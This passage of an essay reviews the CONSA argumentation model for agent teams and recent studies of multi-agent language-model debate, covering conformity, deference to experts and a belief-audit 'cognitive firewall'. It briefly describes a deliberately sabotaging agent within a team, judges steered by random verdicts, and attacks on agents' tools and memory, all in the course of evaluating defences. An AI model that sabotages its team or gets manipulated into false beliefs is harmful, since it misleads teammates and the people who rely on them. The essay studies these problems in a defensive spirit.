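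4. If it has found nothing to reject or improve, it draws one round of further conclusions from the claims at the bottom of the tree and checks those too.
5. If there is still nothing to reject or improve, it accepts the proposal.

An agent can answer a proposal in three ways. Suppose the player argues that the ball is a threat because it is 30 metres from the goal.

- **Rebutting** attacks the claim directly: "The ball is not a threat, because our goalie has it."
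- **Undercutting** attacks the support: "The ball is 50 metres away." The ball might still be a threat for some other reason.
- **Improving support** accepts the claim and gives a better reason for it: "It is a threat, and it is only 10 metres away."

A teammate has more reason than an opponent in court to improve the other side's case, because the team may act on the details as well as the conclusion. For example, it matters to defenders whether the ball is 30 metres away or 10.

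### The commander and the missing position

Tambe and Jung work through a case with five helicopter pilots. The commander plans a firing position for each pilot and radios it to them. Interference blocks one message, so pilot M1 never receives its position. The commander thinks all the messages arrived and tells the team to proceed.

Let T be the team plan of preparing these positions. T needs every role, so it is an AND-combination in STEAM's terms. All the pilots know this, and they have the following warrants:

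- **W1:** AND(T) ∧ AllRolesDone(T) → Achieved(T)
- **W2:** AND(T) ∧ ¬AllRolesDone(T) → ¬Achieved(T)
- **W3:** ¬RoleDone(M1) → ¬AllRolesDone(T)

The commander believes AllRolesDone(T), while M1 believes ¬RoleDone(M1). The argument then goes as follows:

1. The commander claims Achieved(T), with AllRolesDone(T) as its data and W1 as its warrant.
2. M1 looks for direct contradictions and finds none, since it has not yet formed a belief about either statement.
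3. M1 draws out what the commander's data implies. If all the roles are done, then M1's own role is done. This contradicts its belief that it has no position.
4. M1 compares the two beliefs. Its own is stronger because it concerns its own role, so it rejects the commander's data.
5. M1 builds a counter-argument. From ¬RoleDone(M1) and W3 it infers ¬AllRolesDone(T), and from this and W2 it infers ¬Achieved(T).
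6. M1 sends the argument to the whole team but leaves out W2 and W3, which everyone already knows. The pilots adopt the team plan of resolving the conflict.
7. The others give ¬RoleDone(M1) high strength because M1 is the authority on its own role. They accept it, and then accept the two conclusions that follow from it.
8. The commander retracts its claim that T has been achieved and tells the team that it accepts M1's argument.

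M1 undercuts the commander's data and rebuts its conclusion in one argument. The commander had assumed that any message sent had been received, and M1 was in a good position to correct this.

The conflict between the two pilots' stated beliefs appears only in step 3, when M1 works out what the commander's data implies about its own role. But CONSA draws only one round of conclusions, so it could miss a conflict that takes several rounds to find.

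### The other cases

Tambe and Jung also report three other cases, and four surprise variants that they made up to test CONSA's flexibility:

| Case | What happened | What the agents did |
|---|---|---|
| Firing positions | Two pilots reacted to unexpected enemies and ended up much less than a kilometre apart | One proposed that each move 500 metres, and the other accepted. If the other could not move, the first moved a kilometre |
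| Nearest enemy | One scout reported that scouting was complete, but the other had seen a closer enemy | The second scout agreed that scouting was complete and supplied the closer position |
| Threat from the ball | Soccer defenders disagreed about whether the ball was a threat | They did not argue, and each acted on its own belief |
| Variant: only one role needed | The pilots' plan became an OR-combination, so it could succeed without M1 | M1 found no conflict and raised no objection |
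| Variant: two possible objections | M1 could cite either its own unfinished role or a teammate's | M1 sent the stronger argument first, about its own role |
| Variant: enemies appear | Enemy vehicles appeared as two pilots began to discuss their positions | The pilot that saw them first ended the discussion as irrelevant and told the other |
| Variant: a pilot is lost | One of the two pilots was destroyed | The survivor ended the discussion as impossible to complete |

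CONSA's 109 rules handled all of these situations, which is some evidence that the approach is general, especially since changing AND to OR was enough to stop a needless argument. But Tambe and Jung call the evaluation preliminary and qualitative. They did not measure how often CONSA helped, or compare it with a simpler method such as always obeying the commander. No member made a mistake about its own role in any of the cases.

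### When it is better not to argue

The soccer defenders leave their disagreement unresolved because the ball could be in the net before they finish arguing. Tambe and Jung don't give a formula for this decision, but one could follow the pattern of STEAM's rule for messages. Let h be the harm from staying divided, r the chance that arguing would end the division in time to prevent this harm, and c the cost of arguing. Arguing is worthwhile when

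r · h > c

Suppose that h is 10 and c is 1. Pilots who have several minutes before an attack might have an r of 0.9, which makes the left side 9, so they should argue. If r is 0.05 for the defenders, the left side is 0.5, so they should defend without arguing.

The defenders still do not share a belief about the ball, so by the strict standard their relationship has failed. It is rational for them to leave the disagreement unresolved for a few seconds, but doing so is dangerous if only one of them knows about it. If a player announces that the ball is a threat and hears no objection, it may well conclude that its teammates agree and rely on them to help. A brief "I disagree", without reasons, would prevent this misunderstanding.

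### When the authority is wrong

CONSA's rule about authority works in M1's case because a pilot usually knows whether it has received a message. It works less well for the attacker with the faulty sensor. If that attacker says, "I have not reached my way-point", its claim has high strength because it concerns the attacker's own role. A teammate beside it may have much better evidence, but the rule does not account for this. Toulmin's rebuttal could supply an exception, such as "unless its sensor disagrees with everyone else's".

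In the World Cup example, the agent that wrongly reported that it could not use the internet was also describing its own capability. Its teammates believed it, as CONSA's rule would have required.

Recent language-model teams often have the opposite problem. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four discuss a problem for four rounds and then vote. In one task, the teams ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent had the expert reasoning behind the correct ranking. The teams' error was 79% greater than the expert's when they did not know who the expert was, and 82% greater when they did. The difference is well within the margin of error.

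In the transcripts, the other agents often proposed a compromise between the expert's ranking and their own. Teams tended to do worse the more they proposed such compromises, and better the more their members deferred to the expert.

The results were more encouraging on standard tests, where different models are strongest on different questions. On 100 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, teams scored 28% without guidance and 36% when told which member was strongest on each question, while the strongest single model scored 29%. Teams would have scored 47.5% if they had adopted the right answer whenever a member had it. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may defer more readily.

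The habit of compromising can also protect a team from sabotage. When one agent had the worst possible ranking and instructions to sabotage the team, the others' performance hardly suffered. A rule of deferring to authority would probably weaken this protection if the saboteur were in authority.

It may therefore be better to base authority on past accuracy than on a member's role. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that three small language models already give more weight to a peer's stated track record than to its status. The models relied less on a professor with a poor record than on a peer about whom they had no information.

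### When the beliefs are equally strong

In CONSA, an agent rejects a claim only if its own contrary belief is stronger. If the two are equally strong and nothing else in the proposal is wrong, the agent accepts the claim. Such ties may happen often because CONSA has only three levels of strength.

Suppose that A believes p, B believes ¬p, and both beliefs have medium strength. B accepts p if A speaks first, and A accepts ¬p if B does. The evidence is the same either way, so the outcome depends only on who speaks first. If both speak at once and follow the algorithm literally, each accepts the other's claim, so they swap beliefs.

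*Rashomon Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system that stores several perspectives on the same events, treats a tie differently. It uses a method from Phan Minh Dung's theory of argumentation:

1. Accept every argument that no other argument attacks.
2. Add any argument whose attackers are all under attack from arguments already accepted.
3. Repeat until there is nothing to add.

If two arguments attack only each other, the method can't accept either at the first step, so it never accepts either. The system then presents the disagreement without choosing a winner. This represents the evidence more accurately, and it suits a team that can ask someone else or take another measurement. Four robots holding a heavy table may not have time for that, and acting together may matter more than which of two equally likely beliefs they act on. They could use a fixed tie-break, such as following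 the lowest-numbered robot, and record that the question is still open.

### Does debate find the truth?

CONSA can get a team to agree, but the agreement is only as good as the data, warrants and strengths it rests on. Debates between language models test a looser form of argument on a much larger scale.

According to *Debate or Vote* (2025), the discussion itself may contribute little, and most of the benefit of having several agents comes from taking a majority vote. In the paper's mathematical model, each agent updates its beliefs based on what its peers say. Under certain conditions, an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value is the same after a round of debate as before. A single debate can strengthen or weaken that belief, but these changes cancel out on average.

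In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026), a panel of copies of one model, GLM-4.6, debated 200 questions. The panel started with a correct majority on 152 questions and lost it on 6 of them. It corrected 5 of the 48 questions on which the majority was initially wrong. A wrong majority was therefore more likely to change than a correct one (10% against 4%), but accuracy still fell from 76.0% to 75.5% because there were many more correct majorities to lose.

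Batra and colleagues tested what discussion adds by comparing it with extra thinking. Three copies of a model answered questions from a set of 2,400, on subjects such as mathematics, ethics and safety. For three rounds, the copies either read each other's responses or reconsidered their own answers alone. The table gives results in percentage points for questions with a reference answer, excluding those with numerical answers or unreadable responses.

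| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after debate, compared with a vote on the first answers | +1.2 | +0.5 (inconclusive) | +1.2 |
| Unanimous wrong answers after debate, compared with thinking alone | +3.1 | +7.4 | +3.6 |

Debate made the groups slightly more accurate at best, but it also made them more likely to be wrong together. When a group of three agents began split two to one and ended unanimous, it settled on the original majority's answer in 73–83% of cases.

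Batra and colleagues also calculated how many independent voters the three agents were worth:

n = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

ρ is the correlation between the agents' errors. n is 3 if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and 1 if they are always right or wrong together (ρ = 1). On questions where the agents initially disagreed, n was between 1.02 and 1.07 after twelve rounds of debate, so agreement among three debaters is hardly better evidence than one debater's answer. After the same amount of thinking alone, n was between 1.70 and 2.10.

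Agreement can also form quickly. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) asked seven models from different companies to judge whether pieces of code were correct. After one round of debate, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%. Over all three rounds, the majority's accuracy rose only from 91.8% to 92.4%. At first the majority was wrong on 24 pieces of code, and at least one model dissented on 16 of them. By the end it was wrong on 22, and all of those verdicts were unanimous.

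These figures cover 291 of the original 600 pieces of code. Shu had to drop the rest because at least one judge gave an unreadable response in some round. The dropped pieces were more often contested, so the results may be different for harder cases.

Shu also repeated the first round under other conditions to see what caused the agreement. The next table covers the 280 pieces of code with usable responses in every condition.

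| What the judges saw before answering again | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first answers) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| A request to look again, with no other opinions | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts, without reasons | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement appeared when judges simply took a second look. Adding reasons to the bare verdicts increased the effect by only 4.3 points. The judges were also easy to steer, since 89.5% of those who changed their minds after seeing random verdicts moved towards the random majority. In one case, a judge had correctly found a bug but gave in because most reviewers thought the code was right. In Toulmin's terms, the only data it cited was a count of votes.

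Reasons do have some influence on language models. Batra and colleagues found that a peer's reasoning shifted Qwen's preference about twice as much as the peer's bare answer. This is compatible with Shu's result, which measured how often whole panels agreed rather than how messages affected one reader. But the shift does not show that Qwen weighed the reasons well. When Qwen changed its answer during debate, it had already settled on the new answer before writing any reasoning of its own in 65% of cases, compared with 22% when it changed its answer while thinking alone.

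Batra and colleagues used models with at most about 10 billion parameters, and several of Shu's judges were also small or older models. The strongest models of late 2026 may argue better than these. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) found similar conformity in teams of ten copies of a small model, where copies that corrected their own answers in isolation did better than copies that debated.

*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) reports that debaters did better when told to find errors together than when told to compete or simply seek consensus, although they still made some overconfident claims. Finding errors together resembles CONSA's strategy of improving a teammate's support.

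CONSA has some protection against conformity because it compares the strengths of claims and never counts how many members hold them, so M1 alone could convince four other pilots. But this protection depends on CONSA's small set of trusted warrants, and language-model agents can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

If a team has an independent way to check a claim, it seems best to use it before the debate. Shu tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the code on a fifth of its tests. Before the debate, this corrected the panel's verdict on two pieces of code, depending on which judge was replaced. After the debate, it never changed a verdict, because one vote cannot overturn a large majority. Two corrections are very few, but the same limit would apply to any check that counts as a single vote.

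An arbiter could still overrule the panel after the debate, but it would need a way to tell which verdicts were likely to be wrong. Shu reports in *Minority Sentinel* (2026) that when a language model read the full debates and decided when to overrule the majority, only 42.7% of its interventions were correct. A more cautious program trained for this task was right 81.2% of the time.

### Recording why a belief changed

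Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that agents keep an explicit record of each belief and the reasons for changing it. The record has five parts:

- how strongly the agent holds the belief
- how uncertain it is
- the evidence for the belief
- how reliable the source is
- how easily someone could manipulate the agent into holding it

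A "cognitive firewall" checks each proposed change against this record. It limits or rejects large changes that have little evidence, particularly if the message seems to exploit a weakness. Unlike CONSA, which compares a new claim with the agent's existing belief, the firewall compares the size of a change with the evidence for it. An agent might therefore respond to an equally strong opposing claim by becoming less certain, without switching sides.

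The proposal also limits the influence of group opinion. In simplified form:

new belief = belief after weighing the message + γ · λ · (pull of the group's opinion)

Here λ is the usual strength of social influence, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on how much the group's agreement deserves trust. γ is lower when the members rely on the same sources, have little evidence, seem to be coordinating, or all belong to one cluster. If three copies of a model repeat the same notice, γ should be close to 0, so their agreement should have almost no effect.

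Li and colleagues tested a prototype on 1,013 cases of deception involving images and text. It reduced the share of unsafe responses from 67.9% to 8.2% and wrongly blocked 1% of harmless cases. In 400 attacks on agents' tools and memory, it reduced the share in which an agent chose the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero. Their simulations of manipulated beliefs rely on assumptions about how beliefs change, so the results mainly illustrate the idea.

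None of these tests involved honest teammates who disagreed. The firewall could make such disagreements harder to resolve, since a member with a true belief but little evidence might fail to convince anyone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that an extra layer can accumulate errors and block legitimate changes, and that a record of what someone is susceptible to could help a manipulator.

Setting γ correctly is also hard. Batra and colleagues could measure how correlated their debaters' errors were because they had the right answers. Without them, a working team would have to estimate independence from clues such as whether its members use the same model or have read the same documents.

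Even without a good estimate of γ, the record could preserve initial disagreements that are lost in debate. If each of Shu's judges had stored its first verdict and reasons, a checker could still have found the 16 errors on which at least one judge had originally dissented. In the commander's case, the record would show that one side sent a message and the other did not receive it, which suggests that the radio failed.
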